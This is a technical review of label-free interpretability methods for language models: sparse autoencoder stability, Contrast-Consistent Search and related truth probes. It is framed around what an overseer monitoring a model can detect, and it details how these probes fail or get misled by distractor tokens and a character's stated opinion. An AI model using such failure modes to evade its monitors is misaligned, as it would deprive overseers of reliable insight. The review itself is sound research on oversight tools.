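These effects are large and consistent, but the entries may track ways of starting a sentence at least as much as ways of thinking. The small model's steering vectors came from its last layer, where a change can directly affect only the choice of the next token. The steering presumably works by making a step more or less likely to open with a word such as "Wait", which then shapes the rest of the step. A simple keyword search for phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" also agreed with GPT-5's labels on more than 85% of steps.

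Zhang and colleagues also used the dictionary to look for a behaviour that is hard to label word by word. They searched for the entries that most reduced the model's uncertainty about its next token and used them to steer the model. Reflection steps on AIME25 fell from 90.53 to 33.77 and backtracking steps from 35.50 to 5.93. Accuracy went from 23.33% to 20.00%, a difference of one question out of 30. The experiment shows that a label-free dictionary can be searched for a known quantity, since the researchers had chosen low uncertainty as the target beforehand. They present the result as the discovery of a new behaviour, confidence, but an overseer who didn't know what to look for would still have to go through 2,048 unnamed entries.

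A label-free method can also miss a category that is present in the hidden states. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, studied synthetic tasks, such as sorting and finding a path through a grid, that a model can solve by several strategies. Linear probes trained with labels could identify the strategy from the model's hidden states. They then added a small layer and trained it, without labels, to compute a strategy variable from the final-layer state after the prompt. Under the standard objective, the model still produced valid solutions but did not use the variable. The variable corresponded to the strategies only when training put more weight on hard-to-predict tokens. Even then, the same value could stand for different strategies in different tasks.

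### Looking for recurring differences

Sparse autoencoders are trained to rebuild hidden states, so they have to account for as much of the variation in those states as possible, including variation that nobody cares about. In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) instead look for differences that recur between pairs of states. They pair states at random, using each state once on each side of the subtraction, then run k-means on the differences and treat the centre of each cluster as a concept.

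The idea comes from discriminant analysis, a method for separating two labelled groups. If the groups have means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and covariances $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$, the best separating direction is

$$c\propto(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B)^{-1}(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

When both groups spread equally in all directions, this is the difference between their means. Cornet and colleagues treat each sampled pair of states as if they were the means of two groups. They also give less weight to differences along which most states lie near zero and a few lie very far out, because such differences would otherwise produce many near-duplicate concepts.

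They tested the method on image, text and audio models, using datasets with 874 labelled attributes. For each attribute, they trained a one-number probe on every concept and kept the lowest loss. Their method had the lowest loss of the label-free methods on 13 of 20 tasks. Its average rank was 1.65, compared with 2.65 for the next best, a TopK autoencoder. A method can score well on this test if only one of its 6,144 concepts suits the attribute, and finding that concept requires labels.

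A method can also rank well and still perform poorly. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews from the text model DeBERTa's representations, the method had a loss of 0.685, compared with 0.693 for guessing and 0.639 for discriminant analysis with labels.

Across repeated runs, the concepts were more consistent than those of TopK autoencoders in seven of nine settings, though those of the original ReLU autoencoder were more consistent still in five. The comparison included only one text generator, Pythia-70M, so it provides little evidence about the kind of language model an overseer would monitor. Each concept is a direction, so someone also has to choose a cut-off before it defines a category.

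### Whether the entries recur

If a dictionary reflects how a model organises information, training another one from a different seed should give much the same entries. Comparing two dictionaries takes some care because the order of the entries is arbitrary. Researchers measure the similarity of two entries by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and then look for the one-to-one assignment $\pi$ that makes the total similarity as large as possible:

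$$\max_\pi\ \sum_j \cos\left(d_j,\ d'_{\pi(j)}\right)$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment without trying every possible one. It pairs every entry with another, even a very different one, so a pair counts as a match only if it passes a threshold. The usual threshold is a cosine of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two directions at that angle are far from identical but much more similar than expected by chance, since two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035.

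In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with about 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the entries recurred, much less than many researchers had hoped. They used a strict rule, matching the encoder and decoder vectors separately and counting an entry only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

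For dictionaries with 32,768 entries trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine dictionaries on this model, and about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Longer training increased the overlap, and so did using ReLU with a penalty instead of TopK.

Some of the entries without a match were easy to interpret. To score an entry, the researchers had a language model write an explanation from examples and then use it to pick out the texts that activate the entry. An explanation about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, where guessing would score 0.5. The most similar entry in a dictionary trained with another seed had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to that entry and responded to something else. An overseer who trained only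 one dictionary could therefore miss a clear category by chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the space of hidden states but shouldn't be read as a complete list of the model's features.

A dictionary can have this problem even when its reconstruction is good. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2.2% of the entries passed the strict matching test, compared with 28.9% at 50 million tokens. The encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for two-thirds of the entries in the smallest run, but this means little when the cosine similarity is low. In a ReLU dictionary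 from the same study, an entry for medical topics had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Some theorems imply that dictionaries should agree, but these results depend heavily on their assumptions. Zhang and colleagues prove that training recovers the true dictionary, apart from order and scale, if few features are active at once and no two of them point in similar directions. Nobody can observe the true dictionary, so they checked these conditions on the one they had learned, which could meet them even if the true one doesn't. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge, but they assume that there is only one best dictionary, which the experiments with different seeds give reason to doubt.

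### What the unstable entries are

An entry that fails to recur could be noise, or it could be one of several ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues investigated this with 96 TopK dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2 from different seeds. For each entry in one dictionary, they computed the share of the other 95 that had an entry whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. They called an entry stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. About 52% of the entries were stable and 10% unstable. Paulo and Belrose used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so although their dictionaries look less reproducible, the figures aren't directly comparable.

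The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable entries. The researchers switched off some entries of each kind and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Switching off unstable entries did much less damage, even though the researchers switched off four times as many of them to make up for their lower activity. That is reassuring if the categories of interest are common, but an overseer looking for rare failures may care about entries that are seldom active and contribute little on average.

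Individual unstable entries rarely came back under other seeds, but the space they spanned did. The main directions of the unstable entries under one seed accounted for the unstable entries under other seeds almost as well as those seeds' own main directions. One explanation is that the model uses a small space for a group of related features, and each training run produces different axes for it. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe the whole plane, so reconstruction alone gives little reason to prefer one pair over another.

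Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Entries for the first 80 recurred across seeds almost every time, but entries for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This case also violates the conditions of Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because any 20 directions in a plane include at least two within 18 degrees of each other.

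The experiment shows that crowded features can produce this pattern, but the researchers caution that it doesn't prove all unstable entries in real models arise this way. The shared space in GPT-2 is also large. Its effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable entries. Knowing that the unstable entries lie within this space doesn't give an overseer usable categories.

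### Making dictionaries more stable

Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable entries fell with more training but levelled off at about 8%. The choice of sparsity rule affects stability more than extra training does, but the rule that produces the most stable entries also reconstructs the states least accurately.

| Sparsity rule | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Unstable entries | Stable entries |
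|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

The researchers avoided most of this trade-off by combining dictionaries. They pooled the entries from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the entries most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This method requires several training runs instead of one, and the selection removes categories that only one run found.

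A cheaper remedy is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add the term

$$\lambda\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2+\|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\right)$$

to the loss. Since they also fix the length of every dictionary vector at 1, the penalty in practice acts only on the encoder. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M from three seeds. Without the penalty, fewer than 2% of the entries passed the strict matching test. With it, about 35% of the surviving entries did.

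The 35% counts only surviving entries, and about 90% of the entries collapsed during training. In the dictionary used for the steering test, 1,699 of 16,384 were left. If 35% of those recur, about 600 entries are reproducible, compared with at most 330 or so without the penalty. The number of reproducible categories therefore grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the dictionary being smaller, but they didn't train a small dictionary without the penalty to check. Their explanation would fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that small dictionaries overlap more.

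The penalty also seemed to make the entries better for steering. The researchers added an entry's vector to the model's hidden states while it generated text, and a language model judged whether the text had moved towards the entry's explanation. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary dictionary and 13.0% for the penalised one. However, the researchers tested only entries with a valid explanation, which included all 300 sampled from the ordinary dictionary but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised one. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the penalised dictionary's rate to 8.0%.

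### Explanations for a random network

If an entry doesn't recur, a convincing explanation of it may not be good evidence for a category. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with a null model, a GPT-2 with random weights that had learned nothing. They trained dictionaries on it in the same way, and some still got high scores for their explanations. They also cite earlier work by Heap and colleagues, who found that dictionaries trained on random networks can have plausible explanations.

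The hidden state at each position starts from a vector for the token itself, and layers with random weights don't erase all of that information. An entry may therefore respond to a particular word, and an explanation that names the word will correctly predict when the entry is active. But the category comes from the input text, not from anything the network has learned.

Recurrence did distinguish the trained GPT-2 from the random one. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, a large share of the entries in the trained network's dictionaries remained stable, while in the random network's dictionaries the stable share fell sharply and most entries were unstable. An overseer who has trained only one dictionary can't make this comparison, and a readable explanation doesn't replace it.

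## Contrast pairs and the search for consistent answers

An overseer may want to answer a single question, such as whether a model represents a statement as true, rather than learn a whole dictionary of entries. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses data designed around that question. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and many later label-free truth probes build on it.

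CCS relies on a logical property of truth. "Yes" and "No" can't both be the answer to a clear question, so their probabilities should add up to one. Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to have this property, but Farquhar and colleagues later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's loss.

### How the method works

The researchers start with questions that have two mutually exclusive answers. They turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", without labeling which answer is right. For questions about a review's sentiment, the two answers are "Positive" and "Negative". The researchers then run the model on both texts and record the hidden state of the last token in each, $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$.

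The two states in a pair differ for two reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract from each state the mean of its own side:

$$\tilde h_i^+=h_i^+-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde h_i^-=h_i^--\mu^-$$

If the word "Yes" shifts every state by the same vector, subtracting the mean of the "Yes" states removes that shift exactly. The subtraction preserves the difference between true and false answers only if "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. If "Yes" were always right, the subtraction would remove the effect of truth along with the effect of the word. Burns and colleagues balanced how often "Yes" and "No" were right in their datasets, which an overseer without labels could not do.

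The probe is linear, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and reads these centred states. Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for its outputs on the two members of a pair, training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\underbrace{(p^++p^--1)^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min(p^+,p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 add up to 1.1, so the consistency term is 0.01. The smaller output is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.04 and the total is 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent, but the confidence term is 0.25.

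The loss needs both terms because a probe could minimize either one alone without using its input. It could minimize the consistency term by always outputting 0.5, or the confidence term by always outputting 0. Even with both terms, a probe that always outputs 0.4 gets a fairly low loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, so a loss near 0.2 is no sign that the probe has found anything.

Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. To answer a new question, they average $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which gives 0.85 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, and compare the result with 0.5. As Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out, the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when

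$$w\cdot(\tilde h_i^+-\tilde h_i^-)>0$$

so the answer depends only on the difference between the two states. The true statements and the false ones don't have to form two separate groups. In one of their plots, of states from the model T5-base, the probe's boundary did not cleanly divide the two kinds of statement.

### Which end means true

Reversing the signs of $w$ and $b$ turns every output $p$ into $1-p$. If the two outputs for each pair add up to one, the loss doesn't change, so training doesn't favor a probe that gives true statements 0.9 over one that gives them 0.1.

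If the outputs don't add up to one, the original loss favors one set of answers over its reverse, for reasons unrelated to truth. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while the reversed outputs, 0.1 and 0.8, give 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues removed this asymmetry by taking the minimum over $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which makes the loss 0.02 in both cases.

Burns and colleagues used labels to decide which side of the probe meant "true". They scored the predictions both ways round and reported the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%. They also describe a method that needs no labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side on which this combined statement falls is the false side. This method works only if the model can evaluate combined statements and the probe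 separates true statements from false ones.

### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging sentiment, identifying topics and completing stories. They compared CCS with direct questioning, adjusting the model's direct answers so that each option came up half the time. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for direct questioning and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. These averages leave out the model T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for direct questioning. CCS was more accurate than direct questioning on T5 (71.5% against 58.8%) but less accurate on RoBERTa (62.1% against 64.3%).

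An overseer would care most about cases where the model's output is wrong and the probe is right. The researchers tried to create such cases by putting absurd answers before each question, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

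The extra text may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate falsehoods, since putting correct answers in front of the questions had much the same effect. The probe's robustness depended on where it read the states. The 83.8% came from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. With states from the decoder, which produces the answer, the extra text lowered CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as it lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers. The researchers did not test a model that was actively lying.

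"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" gives better evidence that the probes track something general. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset, so it can't depend only on quirks of one dataset. The paper also tests the model DeBERTa with the answer in the middle of the prompt, so that the model's output at the last token reveals little. On Amazon reviews, CCS then reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a classifier that used the outputs.

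### Using the pair differences alone

The four-state example from earlier shows why pairs help even before any training. Suppose the right answer is "Yes" to a question about sport and "No" to one about cookery. With the "Yes" state first, the sport pair is (3,1) and (3,-1), and the cookery pair is (-3,-1) and (-3,1). The "Yes" states and the "No" states each already have a mean of zero. The differences within the pairs are (0,2) and (0,-2). Subtraction removes topic, the more prominent feature in the original states, because both members of a pair share it.

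Burns and colleagues turned this observation into a simpler method. They find the first principal component of the pair differences, $\tilde h_i^+-\tilde h_i^-$, and split the pairs by the sign of their projection onto it. This method has no loss terms to balance and no random starting point. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, 1.1 points below that of CCS. On T0, which the average excludes, it scored 65.3% and CCS scored 77.6%.

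Fry and colleagues compared the methods again on five datasets, using internal states from DeBERTa, GPT-Neo, and the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA. They included probes with random weights in the comparison.

| States | CCS | First component of differences | Random weights | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 69% | 74% | 64% | 88% |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83% | 75% | 63% | 91% |
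| DeBERTa | 77% | 86% | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo | 55% | 57% | 56% | 76% |
| Average | 71% | 73% | 64% | 87% |

The random probes' margin over 50% was about two-thirds of CCS's. Some of that margin comes from choosing the better of the two directions afterwards, and much of the rest probably comes from the pairs, which cancel most of what is unrelated to the answer. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS works because of the paired data and that the exact loss is not essential. Their averages support this, but the two methods differ by eight or nine points on some of the states, with each ahead on some, so the choice of loss still matters in individual cases.

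### Other training targets

To find out what CCS optimises in practice, Fry and colleagues replaced its loss with a simpler one. For a weight vector $w$ of length 1, let $a_i=w\cdot\tilde h_i^+$ and $b_i=w\cdot\tilde h_i^-$ be the positions of a pair's two states along $w$. Their midpoint-displacement loss is

$$\lambda\,\overline{(a_i+b_i)^2}-(1-\lambda)\,\overline{(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The first part keeps the midpoint of each pair near zero, and the second pushes the two states apart. At $\lambda=0$ only the second part remains, and the best direction is the first principal component of the pair differences. At $\lambda=1$ only the consistency requirement remains.

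With $\lambda$ tuned to imitate CCS, the new probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to the CCS probes. This is a close match, since the CCS probes had a similarity of only 0.78 to one another. A different $\lambda$ raised the average accuracy to 76%, but the researchers used labels to choose it, which gives the new loss an advantage over CCS in this comparison.

The principal-component probes were about as accurate as the CCS probes, but the cosine similarity between the two was 0.17. Quite different directions can therefore reach an accuracy of around 70%, so reaching it doesn't identify a single "truth direction" in a model.

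Fry and colleagues also advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the probe for UnifiedQA's encoder gave much more extreme outputs than the one for its decoder, so it appeared more confident. But the encoder probe was right 52.3% of the time, which is close to guessing, while the decoder probe was right 97.8% of the time.

### Why the confidence term matters

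Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested what each part of the CCS loss contributes. They trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b for nine datasets, with 30 seeds per dataset, and used Farquhar and colleagues' symmetric confidence term. When the probes used states from the answer token, accuracy ranged from 100% on a dataset of comparisons to 54% on RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another. Accuracy on some datasets also varied greatly with the seed, as on SNLI, another inference dataset, where it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

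They then removed one term at a time on the five datasets where CCS worked well.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% | 59% |
| Spanish–English translation | 99% | 96% | 64% | 74% |
| Cities and their countries | 99% | 98% | 70% | 67% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% | 64% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% | 58% |

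Researchers usually include a confidence term to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 everywhere, but the term seems to do more than that, because the safeguards in the last column also prevent this and did not make up for its absence. A linear probe without a constant term outputs 0.5 everywhere if its weights are zero or if they point in a direction along which the data don't vary. The safeguards rule out both cases by fixing the length of the weight vector and removing such directions.

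Schouten and Bloem argue that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. The output moves away from 0.5 only when $|w\cdot\tilde h|$ is large, and if $w$ has a fixed length, making this quantity large means pointing $w$ where the states are spread out. In their test on IMDB, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 to the first principal component of the states, while probes trained with the consistency term alone had almost no overlap with the leading components.

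This pull improves accuracy because consistency is uninformative along directions where the states do not vary. Suppose a pair's states lie at 1 and -0.8 along one direction, and both lie at 0.05 along another. Only the first direction separates them, yet its consistency loss is about 0.0017, compared with 0.0006 for the second, so minimizing that loss alone would favor the second. A better measure is how small the sum of the two positions is relative to the positions themselves, which Schouten and Bloem call relative contrast consistency.

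The confidence term only approximates this. It favours high-variance directions, whether or not the two states in a pair differ along them. In the four-state example, the symmetric confidence term alone would favour the topic axis over the truth axis, because the states lie farther out along the topic axis.

### Solving for the direction directly

Relative consistency can replace the two-part loss altogether. Schouten and Bloem's first version looks for the direction that makes the sums vary as little as possible compared with the states. Since $(a+b)^2-(a^2+b^2)=2ab$, this means minimising the products $a_ib_i$. If the rows of $X_+$ and $X_-$ are the centred states of the two sides, then

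$$2\sum_i a_ib_i=w^\top M w,\qquad M=X_+^\top X_-+X_-^\top X_+$$

and the best $w$ of length 1 is the eigenvector of $M$ with the lowest eigenvalue. A computer can calculate it exactly, without a random start. Fry and colleagues' loss at $\lambda=\tfrac12$ leads to the same direction, because it equals twice the average of $a_ib_i$.

For the two pairs in the four-state example, the eigenvalue of $M$ is 36 for topic and -4 for truth, so the method picks truth. The eigenvalue still depends on scale, and stretching the truth axis fourfold would change it from -4 to -64. The second version avoids this by using a ratio:

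$$\frac{\sum_i(a_i+b_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i^2+b_i^2)}$$

The ratio is 0 if the two states always lie at exactly opposite positions and 2 if they always coincide. In the example, it is 0 for truth and 2 for topic, and stretching either axis doesn't change these values. But when there are more dimensions than states, some direction will usually give a ratio of 0 by chance.

Both versions gave nearly the same results as CCS where CCS was reliable. The next table shows accuracies for internal states taken at the full stop after the answer.

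| Dataset | CCS, lowest to highest seed | First component of differences | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% | 94% |
| Cities and their countries | 98–99% | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 92–93% | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| SNLI | 81–93% | 81% | 87% | 87% |
| COPA | 47–52% | 49% | 48% | 47% |
| RTE | 45–68% | 58% | 58% | 56% |

The first principal component of the differences did badly on the top three datasets, where a later component matched the truth direction. The second component scored 97% on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth scored 94% on comparisons. So even after subtracting the means, the simple method can find a larger difference within the pairs instead of the intended one.

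The exact solutions don't show whether a direction is good for changing the model's behaviour. The direction that best separates true from false may not be the direction in which a hidden state would have to move to become the other state in its contrast pair. The two differ when truth overlaps with some other feature in the hidden states. Schouten and Bloem hoped to find each separately, but their equations always gave a single direction for both.

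### What the eigenvalues show

Solving the equations gives every direction and its eigenvalue, ordered from most to least contrastive. If the members of each pair differ in only one respect, one eigenvalue should stand out. One did for Amazon reviews, but for SNLI the values were spread more evenly. The spread was generally wider on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. An overseer can check the eigenvalues without labels and use them as a warning that the pairs differ in more ways than intended. The evidence for this comes from nine datasets and one layer of one model.

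COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, had two eigenvalues that stood out. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects. When Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme values on the first direction, they found that it tracked sentiment. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the answer that the guests went hungry scored 3.2, and the answer that they were gracious scored -2.3. The two answers differed in pleasantness as well as correctness. Subtracting the mean of each side couldn't remove the difference in pleasantness because it varied from question to question.

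The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, compared with at most 68% for CCS under any seed. The second principal component of the pair differences did about as well, at 71%, so this result doesn't depend on the new equations. Identifying the second direction as the one for truth required labels. Without them, an overseer would see two large eigenvalues and have to judge from examples what each direction tracks.

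Schouten and Bloem also used the extra directions deliberately. They wrote four versions of each statement about which country a city is in, with the correct or incorrect country and with or without a negation. A four-way version of their method found three directions. One separated true statements from false ones, another separated correct countries from incorrect ones, and the third separated negated statements from the rest. These are the only three ways to divide the four versions into two equal groups.

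### From two answers to rankings

In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) adapted CCS from yes-or-no questions to ranking tasks, such as ordering countries by size. Eight items form 28 pairs, and comparing each pair in a separate prompt is slow, so the researchers also gave the model each item on its own, as in "The size of China is" followed by a blank. They then trained a probe to turn the hidden state at the blank into a score.

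Their simplest new loss requires the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ of any two items to differ by at least a margin $m$, which they set to 0.2, in whichever direction costs less. This is the same as

$$\max\left(0,\ m-|s_A-s_B|\right)$$

The loss is zero for scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and 0.15 for scores of 0.50 and 0.45. A second version compares two items with a third and requires one of the two to be closer to the third by at least the margin. A third version scores all the items together and favors giving each one a different rank.

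The margin loss doesn't use the opposing answers that CCS relied on. Any direction that spreads the items out can satisfy it, and only the prompt specifies that the spread should reflect size. Stoehr and colleagues think the risk of picking up the wrong prominent feature matters less here, because they mainly want to predict the order correctly.

Tests of the method covered six datasets, three that require factual knowledge and three that supply the information in the prompt. The probes did better than prompting for two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and about as well for MPT-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The version with three items did best on average. The probes carried over best to new ranking tasks when the tasks resembled each other, such as ordering adjectives by intensity.

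The scoring makes these results look better than they are, because it counts a reversed order as correct. Pairwise accuracy can therefore never fall below 50%, and random orderings average well above that for short lists. If the scorer chooses the better direction for each task separately, a random order of five items averages about 66%. The researchers also report rank correlations, and they use results from supervised probes as an upper limit.

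### Harmful and safe statements

A probe might output "Yes" for both a statement and its opposite. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) looked for such contradictions in 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, trained a CCS probe on every layer, and compared the probe's four outputs for each pair.

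Let $s_Y$ and $s_N$ be the outputs for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and $t_Y$ and $t_N$ those for the harmful one. The contradiction index is

$$s_Yt_Y+s_Nt_N$$

which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The second measure, polar consistency, is

$$\pm\tfrac12\left[(s_Y-t_N)^2+(s_N-t_Y)^2\right]$$

Polar consistency is near zero when the probe accepts one statement to the same degree that it rejects the other. It is negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions disagree about which statement the probe favours. For outputs of $s_Y = 0.92$, $s_N = 0.08$, $t_Y = 0.11$ and $t_N = 0.89$, the contradiction index is 0.17 and polar consistency is 0.001.

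Neither measure shows whether a model leans towards the safe statements or the harmful ones, because swapping the two doesn't change either value. The contradiction index can also be misleadingly low, because it is close to zero whenever all four outputs are. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore recommend reading both measures alongside the probe's accuracy at separating harmful from safe statements, which requires labels to calculate.

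That accuracy was often low. In the models with fewer than two billion parameters, only 19% of layers reached 62.5% accuracy, and 1.6% reached 75%. In the larger models, the shares were 52.4% and 28%. Models trained to follow instructions or fine-tuned on tasks such as detecting hate speech tended to have higher accuracy and fewer contradictions.

As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by an average of 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322. The two measures differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between pairs built by negation and pairs that also included rephrasing. These comparisons covered only models that had reached 62.5% accuracy. The control shows that the measures respond to the negation and not just to the form of the sentences. But replacing "not" with "ttt" also makes the two statements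 about men and vulnerability mean almost the same thing, so a probe that tracked whether a statement sounded kind would lose its signal too. The control therefore can't show that the models hold beliefs about harm.

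## Why label-free probes follow the most prominent feature

The consistency requirement in Burns and colleagues' CCS compares only the two answers to a single question, so it does not constrain how a probe's answers to different questions relate to each other. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, as a result, any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the requirement perfectly.

### The arbitrary-feature theorem

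Let $h$ be any rule that gives each question $q_i$ a 0 or a 1. The rule need not have anything to do with the right answer. It might give 1 to questions that mention an animal and 0 to all others. Now define a probe by

$$p_i^+=h(q_i),\qquad p_i^-=1-h(q_i)$$

The proof substitutes these outputs into the loss. They always add up to one, so the consistency term is $(h+1-h-1)^2=0$. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is $\min(h,1-h)^2=0$. The loss is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. The probe's averaged answer equals $h(q_i)$.

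A probe that follows the animal rule answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Do cats lay eggs?". A perfect truth probe would answer "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. Both have zero loss. For 100 questions there are $2^{100}$ such rules (more than $10^{30}$), and each has a probe with zero loss.

A second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1, using the symmetric version of the loss. Given any probe and any rule $g$, replacing both outputs $p$ with $1-p$ wherever the probe's answer differs from $g$ reverses those answers without changing the symmetric loss. The resulting probe follows $g$ and has the same loss as the original.

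In both theorems, the outputs are chosen separately for each question. A linear probe cannot do this because it uses one weight vector for all the questions. Its outputs also lie strictly between 0 and 1, so it can approach zero loss but not reach it. It can follow a given rule only if some direction in the hidden states matches that rule. Such a direction usually exists, even for a random rule, when there are more dimensions than training states, but most rules have none when there are far more questions than dimensions.

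Gradient descent then determines which of the possible rules a linear probe learns. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the result may depend on the prompt, the model and the optimisation algorithm, and that there is no strong argument that any of these favours truth. The confidence term favours high variance, which is a reason to expect the probe to follow the most prominent feature. The theorem itself shows only that a low loss is not evidence that the probe tracks truth.

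### Random words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested which features the probes learn in practice by adding distracting ones to the prompts. They asked Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". They trained each probe on the hidden states from layer 30 of 80, using 50 seeds.

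CCS, k-means and the first principal component of the pair differences all classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the words were added. K-means and the principal component separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. Many of the CCS probes did so perfectly, but others that differed only in their random starting weights did not. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the model's internal states still contained information about sentiment.

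The same words had less effect where the wanted feature was more prominent. On DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, the right answer varied more than the last word did, and k-means and the principal component usually found it. The words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. Prominence matters even without a distractor. On ordinary DBpedia prompts, the label-free methods performed at chance on T5-11B, although a probe trained with labels could solve the task.

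Real datasets are unlikely to end their texts in "Banana" or "Shed", so the researchers also tried something more natural. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her verdict, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. This happened after one mention of her view with Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several with T5-FLAN-XXL. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probes could have done this without representing Alice's beliefs, by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one earlier in the prompt.

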